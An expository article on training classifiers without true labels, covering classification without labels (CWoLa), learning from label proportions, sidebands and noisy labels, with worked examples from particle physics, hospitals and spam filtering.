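# Training classifiers without true labels: mixed samples, control regions, sidebands and the limits of indirect supervision

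## What a classifier needs to know, and what can stand in for a label

A classifier sorts examples into classes using measured quantities. A mail filter, for example, separates spam from legitimate mail, and a program at a particle collider sorts sprays of particles by what produced them. Classifiers are usually built by supervised learning, which starts from a training set in which every example comes with its correct class, called its true label. Often nobody has such labels, but people do know something about whole collections of examples, for instance that one contains a larger share of some class than another. Training on this kind of knowledge is called weak supervision. Particle physicists have developed these methods furthest, mainly for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the proton collider at CERN near Geneva. In their terms, which apply to any two-class problem, the class someone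 is looking for is the signal and everything else is the background.

### Scores, thresholds and efficiencies

A two-class classifier takes the features of an example, written $x$, and returns a score $h(x)$, which should be higher for examples that look more like signal. The user picks a threshold $c$ and keeps the examples with $h(x) > c$. The signal efficiency $\varepsilon_S$ is the share of all signal that passes this cut, and the background efficiency $\varepsilon_B$ is the share of all background that passes:

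$$\varepsilon_S = \Pr(h(x) > c \mid S), \qquad \varepsilon_B = \Pr(h(x) > c \mid B).$$

Suppose a single feature $x$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for background and on 1 for signal. With $h(x) = x$ and a threshold of 1, half of the signal and 16% of the background pass. A threshold of 2 cuts the background to 2.3% but leaves only 16% of the signal.

Plotting one efficiency against the other at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. *Classification without labels* (Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler, 2017) defines the AUC as the probability that a random signal example scores higher than a random background example, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The two normal distributions above give 0.76.

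The AUC averages over many thresholds that nobody would use, which matters when signal is rare. *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024), from one of the large LHC experiments, compared six classifiers on simulated jets, the narrow sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce. The task was to pick out jets from decaying top quarks. The best network, ParticleNet, reached an AUC of 0.961, only slightly above the 0.937 of a simpler baseline. But with thresholds that kept half of the top jets, ParticleNet let through one background jet in 156 and the baseline one in 47. Background jets can outnumber top jets 10,000 to 1, according to *Modern Machine Learning and Particle Physics* (Schwartz, 2021). At that ratio, ParticleNet's cut would leave about 130 background jets for every top jet, and the baseline's about 420.

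### The best possible score

There is a ceiling on what any score can achieve with given features, and Neyman and Pearson, in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), found the score that reaches it. Write $p_S(x)$ for the probability distribution of the features among signal examples and $p_B(x)$ for their distribution among background examples. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, of all selections with the same background efficiency, the one with the highest signal efficiency keeps the examples whose likelihood ratio

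$$L(x) = \frac{p_S(x)}{p_B(x)}$$

lies above some threshold.

If the feature space is divided into small cells, keeping a cell adds signal in proportion to $p_S$ and background in proportion to $p_B$. For a fixed limit on total background, we keep the most signal by taking cells in decreasing order of $L = p_S/p_B$, the signal gained per unit of background, until we reach the limit. *QCD Masterclass Lectures on Jet Physics and Machine Learning* (2024) makes the same argument with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. The best region $R$ maximises $\int_R (p_S - \lambda p_B)\,dx$, so it contains exactly the points where $p_S/p_B > \lambda$.

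This argument depends only on the order of the examples. Any increasing function of $L$ is an equally good score, because it gives the same order and so the same cuts and ROC curve. For the two normal distributions, $L(x) = e^{x - 1/2}$, which rises with $x$, so the raw feature is already an optimal score. No neural network could push the AUC above 0.76 without further features.

The lemma assumes that both distributions are completely known, a condition that *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) describes as ideal. With dozens or hundreds of features, nobody can write down $p_S$ and $p_B$, and filling a histogram with that many dimensions would take an impractical amount of data. People can usually get only samples.

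### A trained classifier estimates a ratio between samples

Take two equally large samples whose features follow the distributions $p_1$ and $p_2$. Mark every example in sample 1 with a 1 and every example in sample 2 with a 0, and train $h$ to predict the mark. The standard training penalty, cross-entropy, is $-\log h(x)$ for an example from sample 1 and $-\log(1 - h(x))$ for one from sample 2. At a given $x$ the average penalty is then proportional to

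$$-p_1(x)\log h(x) - p_2(x)\log\bigl(1 - h(x)\bigr).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $h$ to zero gives $p_1/h = p_2/(1-h)$, and so

$$h(x) = \frac{p_1(x)}{p_1(x) + p_2(x)}, \qquad \frac{h(x)}{1 - h(x)} = \frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}.$$

If three out of four examples near some $x$ come from sample 1, the best prediction there is 0.75 and the ratio is 3. Squared error leads to the same formula. When the samples differ in size, the ratio is multiplied by $N_1/N_2$, which does not change the ordering of examples. Statisticians call this the likelihood-ratio trick, and *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) used it to turn likelihood-ratio estimation into a classification problem.

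The formula holds exactly only with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to reach the minimum. In *Learning Likelihood Ratios with Neural Network Classifiers*, Rizvi, Pettee and Nachman (2023) tested how closely real networks estimate a known ratio, using two normal distributions centred on +0.1 and −0.1. The true ratio lies between about 0.8 and 1.2 for most examples. They trained 100 networks on a million examples, averaged the estimates, and found a mean error of 0.008 with cross-entropy. The largest errors were far into the tails, where the networks had hardly any data and were extrapolating. Smaller training sets made the estimates worse.

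The derivation doesn't require sample 1 to be signal or sample 2 to be background. A classifier trained on any two samples estimates how probable given features are in one sample relative to the other. If the samples are pure signal and pure background, this ratio is $L$. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler proved that impure samples can also work if they differ only in how much signal they contain. If the samples also differ in something irrelevant, such as the detector settings used to record them, the estimated ratio will reflect that difference too.

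### Why true labels may be missing

Every photograph of a cat or a dog has a correct label, even if a blurred one is hard to judge, but a particle collision may not have one. In quantum mechanics, a process that makes a Higgs boson and one that does not can produce the same final particles, and the two processes then interfere. The probability of the outcome is $|\mathcal{M}_S + \mathcal{M}_B|^2$, where $\mathcal{M}_S$ and $\mathcal{M}_B$ are complex numbers for the signal and background processes. Expanding the square gives a cross term that belongs to neither process. Schwartz concludes that whether a particular event contained a Higgs boson is an unanswerable question. The cross term is often small, and physicists then treat the data as a plain mixture of signal and background events. Even then, the detector records only the outgoing particles, and where the signal and background distributions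 overlap, those particles do not determine which process produced them.

*Jet Substructure at the Large Hadron Collider* (Larkoski, Moult and Nachman, 2017) contrasts jet physics with industry and other sciences, where experts provide high-quality labels. But labelling by hand is slow. The ATLAS top-tagging networks trained on about 9 million jets. If a person could label a jet by eye in ten seconds, labelling that many would take almost three years of non-stop work.

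Physicists usually get true labels from simulation, where the program records which particle started each jet. LHC simulations are very good, but as Schwartz points out, they were not designed to reproduce every subtle correlation that a modern network might exploit, and a network can learn quirks of the simulation as readily as facts about nature. *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* reports that when the collaboration varied the simulated jets within the known uncertainties, the performance of the strongest classifiers generally changed the most, although one image-based network was both weak and unstable. The test used simplified uncertainties, so its results are better for ranking the classifiers' sensitivity to these variations than for putting error bars on their performance.

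In *Weakly Supervised Classification in High Energy Physics*, Dery, Nachman and colleagues (2017) studied the effect of training on inaccurate simulation when telling quark jets from gluon jets. They distorted the features of simulated jets to imitate a measured disagreement between simulation and data, then used the distorted jets in place of real data. A classifier trained on the undistorted jets, with true labels, was about 10% off when applied to the distorted ones. They avoided this error by training on the distorted jets with no labels except the share of quark jets in each of 12 groups, which ranged from 0.21 to 0.32. Theorists can calculate such shares more reliably than they can calculate the features of a jet.

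### What stands in for the label

The shares in that experiment are a label proxy, a statistical stand-in for the true label. Other proxies are the name of the sample an example came from, a noisy label, a weight, or a rule that guesses the class. *Unsupervised and lightly supervised learning in particle physics* (2024) sorts the possibilities by what is wrong with the supervision, which can be incomplete, with true labels for only some examples; inexact, with information about groups instead of individual examples; or inaccurate, with a label on every example but some of them wrong.

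Many of the samples that physicists use depend on one particular feature, the invariant mass. It combines the energies $E_i$ and momenta $\vec{p}_i$ of a set of particles into

$$m = \sqrt{\Bigl(\sum_i E_i\Bigr)^2 - \Bigl|\sum_i \vec{p}_i\Bigr|^2}$$

If a group of particles all came from the decay of one parent, their invariant mass $m$, calculated from their total energy and momentum, is the parent's mass. A short-lived particle, or resonance, therefore shows up as a peak in a histogram of $m$. The Higgs boson's peak is at 125 GeV, where 1 GeV is slightly more than the mass of a proton in units where the speed of light is 1. Background events usually spread smoothly over a wide range of masses.

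For example, in a search for an unknown particle with a mass of 3,000 GeV that decays into two jets, the main kinds of sample are as follows.

- A *mixed sample* holds both classes in some proportion, without true labels. All the jet pairs that the detector recorded form one, if the particle exists.
- The *signal fraction*, $f$, is the share of a sample that is signal; 20 decays of the new particle among 10,000 jet pairs make $f = 0.002$. The features of a mixed sample follow $f\,p_S(x) + (1-f)\,p_B(x)$.
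- The *signal region* is the part of the data where signal may be present, here perhaps the pairs with masses from 2,800 to 3,200 GeV.
- A *control region* is a part of the data that some selection leaves with little or no signal, such as pairs whose jets leave at very different angles to the beam, a pattern less typical of a heavy particle's decay.
- A *sideband* is a control region made of the ranges next to the signal region in one variable, for example masses from 2,400 to 2,800 and from 3,200 to 3,600 GeV.
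- The *reference sample* is the sample, supposedly with little or no signal, with which the target data are compared. The jet pairs in the sidebands can serve as one.

A control region is a particular part of the data, whereas a reference sample is defined by how it is used. In *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2025) ran a search of this type on jet pairs with two different reference samples, one built from corrected simulation and the other from altered sideband data. The *target population* is the set of examples to which the classifier will ultimately be applied, here the jet pairs in the signal region.

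### Comparing samples and looking for outliers

Outlier detection also searches for something unknown without labels, and it is easy to confuse with comparing samples. It scores each event by how rare it is under the background, in effect by $1/p_B(x)$. A common tool is the autoencoder, a network trained on background to compress an event to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error marks an event as unusual. Comparing samples instead relies on events of some kind being more frequent in the target data than in the reference sample, and it can work even if no single event looks odd.

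Rarity is a problematic criterion because it depends on the choice of variables. Suppose the density of a quantity $y$ peaks at zero and falls off exponentially, and someone records its positive square root $z$ instead. The density of $z$ is proportional to $z e^{-kz^2}$ for some constant $k$, so it is zero at $z = 0$. An event at $y = 0$ therefore lies at the peak of the first distribution but at a point of zero density in the second, as Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026) note in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*.

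A likelihood ratio does not have this problem. Under an invertible change of variable from $x$ to $y$, every density picks up the same factor $|dx/dy|$ (the Jacobian determinant, when there are several features):

$$\frac{p_1(y)}{p_2(y)} = \frac{p_1(x)\,|dx/dy|}{p_2(x)\,|dx/dy|} = \frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}.$$

In the earlier example of two normal distributions, an event at $x = 2$ lies in the thin tail of the background, where the density is 0.05, compared with 0.40 at the centre. Replacing $x$ with its cumulative probability under the background (the share of background events with smaller values) makes the background density exactly 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so no event is rarer than any other. The ratio of signal to background at that event stays at 4.5.

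Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, tested this with trained networks on a two-feature version of the same example. An autoencoder and a network that estimates $p_B$ directly both found the signal reasonably well in the original variables. Both failed after the cumulative transformation, and after another one, $\tanh(x+2)$, they systematically discarded signal. A classifier trained to separate pure background from a mixture containing signal performed the same in all three sets of variables. Real networks still train better on sensibly scaled inputs, so the invariance is never quite perfect in practice. Methods that score by density violate the general principle stated in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) that, given unlimited data and model capacity, the result of an anomaly search should not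 change under any continuous invertible change of representation.

Outlier detection is still useful because it can flag a single strange event as the data arrive and works about equally well however little signal there is. However, it will miss a signal of any strength that lies where background events are common. Amram and colleagues recommend it for real-time selection and for cases where nobody can construct a reference sample. For signals that appear as an excess of similar events, they prefer comparing samples. That method has the demanding requirement that the background in the reference sample follow the same distribution as the background in the target data.

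## Why two impure samples can be enough

With unlimited data, a classifier trained to tell two impure samples apart can separate signal from background as well as one trained on true labels. One sample must hold a larger share of signal than the other, but nobody has to know either share. Metodiev and colleagues named this method classification without labels, or CWoLa (pronounced "koala").

### The theorem

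Call the samples $M_1$ and $M_2$ and their signal fractions $f_1$ and $f_2$. The features in each follow a mixture of the same two distributions:

$$p_{M_1}(x) = f_1\,p_S(x) + (1-f_1)\,p_B(x), \qquad p_{M_2}(x) = f_2\,p_S(x) + (1-f_2)\,p_B(x).$$

The best classifier for telling $M_1$ from $M_2$ ranks examples by the ratio of these distributions. Dividing both by $p_B(x)$ expresses that ratio, written $L_{M_1/M_2}$, in terms of the true likelihood ratio $L = p_S/p_B$:

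$$L_{M_1/M_2} = \frac{f_1 L + 1 - f_1}{f_2 L + 1 - f_2}.$$

The derivative with respect to $L$ is

$$\frac{dL_{M_1/M_2}}{dL} = \frac{f_1(f_2 L + 1 - f_2) - f_2(f_1 L + 1 - f_1)}{(f_2 L + 1 - f_2)^2} = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{(f_2 L + 1 - f_2)^2}.$$

This is positive everywhere if $f_1 > f_2$. The sample ratio then increases with $L$, so the two ratios put all examples in the same order. Since the order alone determines the ROC curve, the best classifier for $M_1$ against $M_2$ is also the best one for signal against background. If $f_1 < f_2$, the order is reversed. Without knowing which sample has the larger fraction of signal, we may therefore mistake high scores for signal when they indicate background.

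The ratio $L$ can take any value from zero to infinity, but the sample ratio stays between $(1-f_1)/(1-f_2)$, where there is only background, and $f_1/f_2$, where there is only signal. With 80% signal in one sample and 20% in the other, the sample ratio lies between 0.25 and 4.

Suppose 60% of patients at one hospital have an infection, compared with 30% at another. A blood marker is high in 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people. The share of patients with a high reading is then $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 56\%$ at the first hospital and $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 38\%$ at the second.

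| Marker | Infected | Healthy | True ratio | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Sample ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 20% | 4 | 56% | 38% | 1.47 |
| Low | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 44% | 62% | 0.71 |

Someone who has only the two hospitals' records, without any diagnoses, can calculate the sample ratios. These ratios correctly show that a high reading points to infection, but they greatly understate how strongly.

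### What the theorem assumes

The theorem has four premises:

- The signal fractions differ. If $f_1 = f_2$, the sample ratio is 1 everywhere and there is nothing to learn.
- Signal examples follow the same distribution $p_S$ in both samples, and background examples the same $p_B$. Physicists call this sample independence.
- The training data are unlimited.
- The model is flexible enough to represent the best classifier, and training finds it.

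More data cannot repair a failure of sample independence, for instance if the two hospitals measured the marker with different machines.

Metodiev and colleagues also note that the theorem covers only two classes and that the training data must contain the signal, which is a problem in a search for a particle that may not exist. They add that a classifier trained on one kind of event may perform differently on another, though this can also happen when training with true labels.

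Real training sets are finite, so a gap usually remains between CWoLa and full supervision (training on true labels). Cohen, Freytsis and Ostdiek (2017) measured this gap on artificial data with three features in *(Machine) Learning to Do More with Less*. Training on two samples of 200,000 events, one with 40% signal and the other with 70%, gave an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.977 for full supervision. But at a strict threshold that kept 40% of the signal, the fully supervised networks let through about 0.04% of the background, while those trained on the mixed samples let through 0.1–0.2%.

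### Setting a threshold

CWoLa ranks examples without the fractions, but the ranking does not tell anyone what share of the signal or background will pass a given cut. To find that out, let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the shares of the two samples that pass, which anyone can count. They depend on the two efficiencies through

$$r_1 = f_1\,\varepsilon_S + (1-f_1)\,\varepsilon_B, \qquad r_2 = f_2\,\varepsilon_S + (1-f_2)\,\varepsilon_B,$$

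and solving for the efficiencies gives

$$\varepsilon_S = \frac{(1-f_2)\,r_1 - (1-f_1)\,r_2}{f_1 - f_2}, \qquad \varepsilon_B = \frac{f_1 r_2 - f_2 r_1}{f_1 - f_2}.$$

If a high reading counts as a positive test, the hospital figures give $\varepsilon_S = (0.7 \times 0.56 - 0.4 \times 0.38)/0.3 = 80\%$ and $\varepsilon_B = (0.6 \times 0.38 - 0.3 \times 0.56)/0.3 = 20\%$, which are the correct values. If someone wrongly assumes that 50% of the first hospital's patients are infected instead of 60%, the same formulas give a background efficiency of 11% and a signal efficiency of 101%, which is impossible and so reveals the mistake. Assuming 55% would be a harder mistake to notice, because the resulting efficiencies of 88% and 16% look reasonable.

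Metodiev and colleagues suggest training on two large samples with unknown fractions, then calibrating the threshold on two smaller samples with known fractions. The hospitals could get these smaller samples by giving a few hundred patients a slower, more reliable test. For jets, theoretical calculations can supply the fractions.

The fractions can be estimated from the mixed samples themselves if, in addition, some feature values occur practically only in signal and others practically only in background. Statisticians call such classes mutually irreducible. The sample ratio then reaches both its limits, $(1-f_1)/(1-f_2)$ and $f_1/f_2$, so its lowest and highest values give two equations for the two unknown fractions. *Quark-versus-gluon tagging in CMS Open Data with CWoLa and TopicFlow* (Dolan, Gargalionis and Ore, 2023) applies this approach, known as jet topics, to real collisions.

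The condition fails in the hospital example. The sample ratios are 0.71 and 1.47, and solving the two equations gives infection rates of 56% and 38% instead of the true 60% and 30%. The estimates equal the shares of high readings in the two samples because the method assumes that every infected patient has a high reading and every healthy patient a low one. In general, the method gives the most sharply separated pair of classes that could have produced the samples. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) interprets the condition this way for the mathematically equivalent problem of randomly flipped labels.

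Wrong fractions do much more harm to a threshold than to a ranking. Cohen and colleagues labelled every event with the supposed signal fraction of its sample and trained with cross-entropy. For two equally large samples with labels $t_1$ and $t_2$, the best output is

$$h(x) = \frac{t_1\,p_{M_1}(x) + t_2\,p_{M_2}(x)}{p_{M_1}(x) + p_{M_2}(x)},$$

which rises or falls steadily with $p_{M_1}/p_{M_2}$ unless $t_1 = t_2$. Almost any two labels therefore lead to the same ranking, and this procedure is really CWoLa under another name. In their experiment, the label on the 70% sample took values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 100 networks trained at each value. The AUC hardly changed except at 0.4, where both samples had the same label and the networks guessed at random. With a label of 0.2, below that of the other sample, signal received the lower scores, so a cut had to keep events below the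 threshold.

With several samples, the full order of their signal fractions need not be known. The method in *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) requires only knowing which sample in one pair has the higher signal fraction. It uses that pair to assign provisional labels, selects the examples with the most confident labels, estimates all the fractions from them and then trains the final classifier.

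### The price of impurity

Subtracting one mixture from the other gives

$$p_S(x) - p_B(x) = \frac{p_{M_1}(x) - p_{M_2}(x)}{f_1 - f_2}.$$

So the difference between the mixed samples is the difference between the classes multiplied by $f_1 - f_2$. Random fluctuations shrink only with sample size $N$, as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so $N$ must grow roughly as $1/(f_1-f_2)^2$ to keep the difference equally clear. Samples with 80% and 20% signal need about 2.8 times as much data as pure ones, the two hospitals' samples about 11 times as much, and samples with 51% and 49% about 2,500 times as much.

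With 100 patients from each hospital, the expected difference in the share of high readings is 18 percentage points and its standard error is about 7 points, so the difference would usually be visible. If the infection rates were 48% and 42%, the expected difference would be only 3.6 points, and detecting it as reliably would take about 2,500 patients from each hospital.

Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*, derived the same dependence for a method that estimates a classifier's error rate from two unlabelled samples. It counts every example as both signal and background, with positive and negative weights that make the mistakes cancel on average. Let $\pi$ be the share of signal in the target population. The average penalty is then

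$$R = \mathbb{E}_{M_1}\!\left[\frac{(1-f_2)\pi\,\ell_S - f_2(1-\pi)\,\ell_B}{f_1-f_2}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{M_2}\!\left[\frac{f_1(1-\pi)\,\ell_B - (1-f_1)\pi\,\ell_S}{f_1-f_2}\right],$$

where $\ell_S$ and $\ell_B$ are the penalties an example would receive if it were signal or background. When the fractions are close, the weights are large and magnify every random fluctuation. If $\pi$ is one half, the bound on the excess error is proportional to $1/\bigl((f_1-f_2)\sqrt{N}\bigr)$ for two samples of size $N$, so the data needed to reach a given bound grow as $1/(f_1-f_2)^2$.

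With plenty of data, the effect of making the two mixtures more similar can be mild. On images of handwritten digits sorted into two groups, Lu and colleagues' method had an error rate of 2.3% with fractions of 0.9 and 0.1, 3.0% with 0.8 and 0.2, and 4.2% with 0.7 and 0.3. On small colour photographs, the error rate rose from 10.1% to 11.9% over the same range. Giving the method fractions that were off by up to a fifth of their value changed most of these results by at most 0.1 percentage points.

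A small gap between the fractions also makes training less reliable. Dery and colleagues kept one sample at 20% signal and raised the other from 20% to 70%, training 100 networks at each step from different random starting points. As the gap widened, the median AUC improved only a little, but the spread between networks shrank considerably. A single network trained on samples with similar fractions could therefore perform poorly by chance.

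These drawbacks do not change the rate at which learning improves with more data. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) proved this for a broad family of imperfect data, including noisy and partial labels. If a linear operation can undo the corruption on average, the error bound still falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, but with a larger constant. The paper also derived a rule for spending a fixed budget, in which the first purchase is the type of data with the lowest price per example multiplied by the square of that constant. For mixed samples, halving the gap between the fractions is therefore worthwhile only if each example then costs at most a quarter as much.

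### Learning from label proportions

Before CWoLa, physicists had tried a method that does use the fractions, called learning from label proportions (LLP). It adjusts a classifier until its average output on each sample matches that sample's known signal fraction. A typical loss is

$$\ell_{\text{LLP}} = \sum_a \Bigl(f_a - \frac{1}{N_a}\sum_{i \in M_a} h(x_i)\Bigr)^2,$$

where the outer sum runs over the samples $M_a$ and $N_a$ is the number of examples in each.

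This loss is useless with a single sample. If 60% of the sample is signal, any classifier whose average output is 0.6 has a loss of zero, including one that outputs 0.6 for every example. Lu and colleagues proved more generally that, when the classes do not overlap, no reweighting of the penalties on one unlabelled sample gives an unbiased estimate of a classifier's error rate, even if the signal fractions of the sample and the target population are known. Two samples can give an unbiased estimate if their signal fractions differ and both are known, along with that of the target population.

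Two samples rule out the constant solution, because a constant cannot average 0.6 in one and 0.3 in the other. Let $m_S$ and $m_B$ be the classifier's average outputs on signal and background. Its average on sample $a$ is $f_a m_S + (1-f_a) m_B$, which equals $f_a$ for two different fractions only if $m_S = 1$ and $m_B = 0$. If outputs must lie between 0 and 1, only a perfect classifier has zero loss.

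If outputs can take any value, a poor classifier can also have zero loss. In the hospital example, a score of 1.33 for high readings and −0.33 for low ones gives exactly the right averages, 0.6 and 0.3. Any feature whose average differs between the classes can be shifted and stretched in the same way to give zero loss, however badly it separates them. Consistent with this, Komiske, Metodiev and colleagues (2018) found in *Learning to Classify from Impure Samples with High-Dimensional Data* that their networks fell into trivial solutions unless the outputs were restricted to the range from 0 to 1.

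They also found that the restricted networks gave almost every example a score close to 0 or close to 1. The loss depends on the classifier only through $m_S$ and $m_B$, and by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best combinations of these averages for outputs between 0 and 1 come from hard cuts on the likelihood ratio. The method therefore tends to find a single cut instead of a graded ranking. For the two hospitals, the loss is smallest when a high reading gets a score of 0.98 and a low one gets 0. Neither score is a probability of infection. A patient with a high reading has an 86% chance of being infected at the first hospital and a 63% chance at the second.

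So for two large samples, knowing the fractions does not improve on CWoLa's ranking. It does supply a threshold, and the loss that uses the fractions extends to more than two samples. CWoLa requires pooling several samples into two, which dilutes the richer ones.

### Proportions for many small groups

Outside physics, people often know the proportions for thousands of small groups, usually called bags. In online advertising, for example, some web browsers now protect privacy by reporting only how many purchases followed from a group of ad clicks, not which clicks led to them. Advertisers still want to predict whether each click will lead to a purchase.

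Most of the theory assumes that the bags are random draws from one population, so their expected signal fractions are all the same. *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods that need different expected fractions then fail. The usable information is in the chance differences between bags. A bag that happens to contain more purchases than average should also contain more clicks of the kind that lead to purchases.

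The actual fractions in random bags of $k$ examples differ by roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$. Substituting this for $f_1 - f_2$ in the rule for two mixed samples suggests that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to $k$.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues proved a result of this form for squared error. Let $\beta$ be the acceptable regret, the amount by which the classifier's expected loss may exceed that of the best available model. Their methods need about $k/\beta^2$ examples in general and about $k/\beta$ in the favourable case where one of the candidate models gives the true class probabilities. No method can do better than $k/\beta$ in general. Earlier guarantees were $k^2/\beta^2$ and $k^3/\beta$. For bags of $k = 100$ and a regret of 0.01, the guarantee in the favourable case fell from about 100 million examples to about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

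The simplest case is choosing between two candidate models. If the models predict different overall numbers of purchases, the total over all bags may be enough to decide between them, and the bag size does not matter. The choice is harder if both predict the same total. The only evidence is then how well each model's predictions match the variation from bag to bag, and the number of examples needed is proportional to the bag size $k$.

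In *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions*, Applebaum, Dick and colleagues (2025) extended these rates to many other losses, including cross-entropy, and to more than two classes. They estimate a model's loss by multiplying two deviations for each bag: how far its share of positives is above average, and how far the model's summed predictions, suitably transformed, are above average. The variance of this estimator does not grow with bag size, as an earlier estimator's did. As a result, $m$ bags provide roughly as much information about the labels as $m$ individual labels, so a million clicks in bags of 100 are about as informative as 10,000 labelled clicks.

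Real bags are seldom random. In election results, for example, each bag is a region, and people in the same region tend to be alike. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching*, found that methods designed for random bags do worse when similar examples are grouped together. They proposed that the classifier's predictions should match both the share of positives in each bag and the share of ordered pairs in which both members are positive. In a bag of $m$ examples with $z$ positives, the share of such pairs is $z(z-1)/(m(m-1))$.

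If each bag contains one example of type A and one of type B, and bags contain one positive on average, matching averages shows only that the two types' probabilities of being positive add up to 1. If both examples are positive in 21% of the bags, the probabilities also multiply to 0.21, so they must be 0.7 and 0.3. We would need bags with other combinations of types to tell which is which. Ma and colleagues proved that matching higher-order moments can only narrow the set of solutions, and that the true probabilities always stay in it. They use moments because calculating the exact likelihood of the observed proportions is infeasible for typical problems, such as ten classes in bags of 64.

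Their method, however, requires that examples with the same features have the same probability of being positive in every bag, whereas CWoLa requires that each class have the same distribution of features in every sample and lets those probabilities differ between samples. The two hospitals meet CWoLa's condition but not the other, because a high reading means an 86% chance of infection in one and 63% in the other hospital. Random bags from one population satisfy both conditions.

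### Tests on quark and gluon jets

Metodiev and colleagues first tried CWoLa on a single feature with a normal distribution for each class, divided into 50 bins. They compared it with full supervision and with LLP, using training samples of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 events. The two mixed samples had opposite compositions, such as 80% and 20% signal. CWoLa and LLP performed almost identically. They did poorly when the training samples were small or the fractions were close to 50%, and approached the performance of full supervision as the samples grew and the fractions moved apart. This matches the $1/(f_1-f_2)^2$ rule, under which 10,000 events at 55% and 45% are equivalent to only about 100 pure ones.

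They also gave LLP the wrong fractions when the true ones were 80% and 20%. This made little difference unless the supplied values were close to 50%. CWoLa does not use the fractions in training, so it was unaffected.

Their more realistic test was to separate quark jets from gluon jets. Gluons carry about twice as much of the charge of the strong force, so their jets tend to contain more particles and to be wider. The network received five features of each jet, all of the form

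$$\lambda^\kappa_\beta = \sum_i z_i^\kappa\,\theta_i^\beta,$$

where $z_i$ is the share of the jet's transverse momentum carried by particle $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its angular distance from the jet's axis, relative to the jet's radius. With $\kappa = \beta = 0$ this is the number of particles, and with $\kappa = \beta = 1$ it is a measure of width. The other three features describe how unevenly the particles share the momentum, the jet's mass, and another version of its width.

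The researchers mixed jets from simulated decays of a 500 GeV particle in various proportions to make training sets of 25,000 and 150,000 events, and repeated each training ten times. Performance held up under much more mixing with the larger set. With 150,000 events and quark fractions of 80% and 20%, CWoLa performed about as well as a network trained on pure samples, and both beat every feature used alone. But sample independence was guaranteed because both samples came from the same pool of jets. In real data, a quark jet recoiling against a Z boson (a heavy particle that carries the weak force) differs slightly from one recoiling against another jet, because soft radiation connects each jet to the rest of the event.

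Five features are few for a modern network. In 2018 Komiske and colleagues used 33 × 33 pixel images of jets, which have over a thousand features, and many combinations of values never occur in training. They also tested sample independence by simulating two natural sources of jets. Quark jets made up 88% of the jets in events with a Z boson and a jet, and 37% in events with two jets. For comparison, they made artificial mixtures with the same fractions from a single source.

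| Method | Natural samples (AUC) | Artificial mixtures (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| CWoLa | 0.8626 ± 0.0020 | 0.8621 ± 0.0019 |
| LLP | 0.8544 ± 0.0019 | 0.8549 ± 0.0018 |

The natural samples did no worse than the artificial ones, so in this simulation any difference between the two kinds of quark jet was too small to matter. CWoLa slightly outperformed LLP and kept improving as the training set grew from 100,000 to a million events, while LLP levelled off.

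LLP was also harder to train. Networks learn from small batches of data, and LLP compares the average output on each batch with the signal fraction of the whole sample. If the sample has 20% signal, the fraction in a batch of 64 events typically differs from 20% by about 5 percentage points, and in a batch of 4,000 by only 0.6 points. Komiske and colleagues therefore used batches of 4,000 for LLP, compared with 400 for CWoLa. Adding more samples with intermediate fractions did not noticeably help LLP, despite considerable effort on the design of the network.

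All of these tests used simulated jets, but Dolan and colleagues trained on real collisions that the CMS experiment at the LHC recorded in 2011. Their first sample had 41,773 events containing a Z boson and a jet, and their second had 82,162 events with at least two jets. According to simulation, about 74% of the jets in the first sample and 28% of those in the second came from quarks. They trained CWoLa and another weakly supervised method on these data and compared them with networks trained on simulated jets with true labels. Some features of the jets in the second sample differed between simulation and data by around 25%.

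Nobody knows which real jets came from quarks, so the researchers inferred each classifier's performance from estimated quark fractions. Under all three estimates they tried, the ranking of the weakly and fully supervised classifiers on real jets was the reverse of their ranking on simulated jets.

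## Noisy labels, one clean class, and statistical weights

Mixed samples also arise when every example has a label but some of the labels are wrong. Suppose a mail provider has 1,000 messages, of which 300 are spam. Users fail to report 40% of the spam, and they report 10% of the legitimate mail by mistake. Their reports split the messages into two piles:

| Pile | Spam | Legitimate | Signal fraction |
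|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 180 | 70 | 72% |
| Not reported | 120 | 630 | 16% |

If the mistakes depend only on a message's class, the spam in each pile is a random draw from all spam, and likewise for the legitimate mail. The piles then differ only in their proportion of spam. By the mixed-sample theorem, a classifier trained to tell them apart will rank messages correctly.

In general, let $\rho_S$ be the probability that a signal example carries the background label, $\rho_B$ the probability that a background example carries the signal label, and $\pi$ the share of signal among all examples. The examples labelled signal and those labelled background then have the signal fractions

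$$f_1 = \frac{\pi(1-\rho_S)}{\pi(1-\rho_S) + (1-\pi)\rho_B}, \qquad f_2 = \frac{\pi\rho_S}{\pi\rho_S + (1-\pi)(1-\rho_B)},$$

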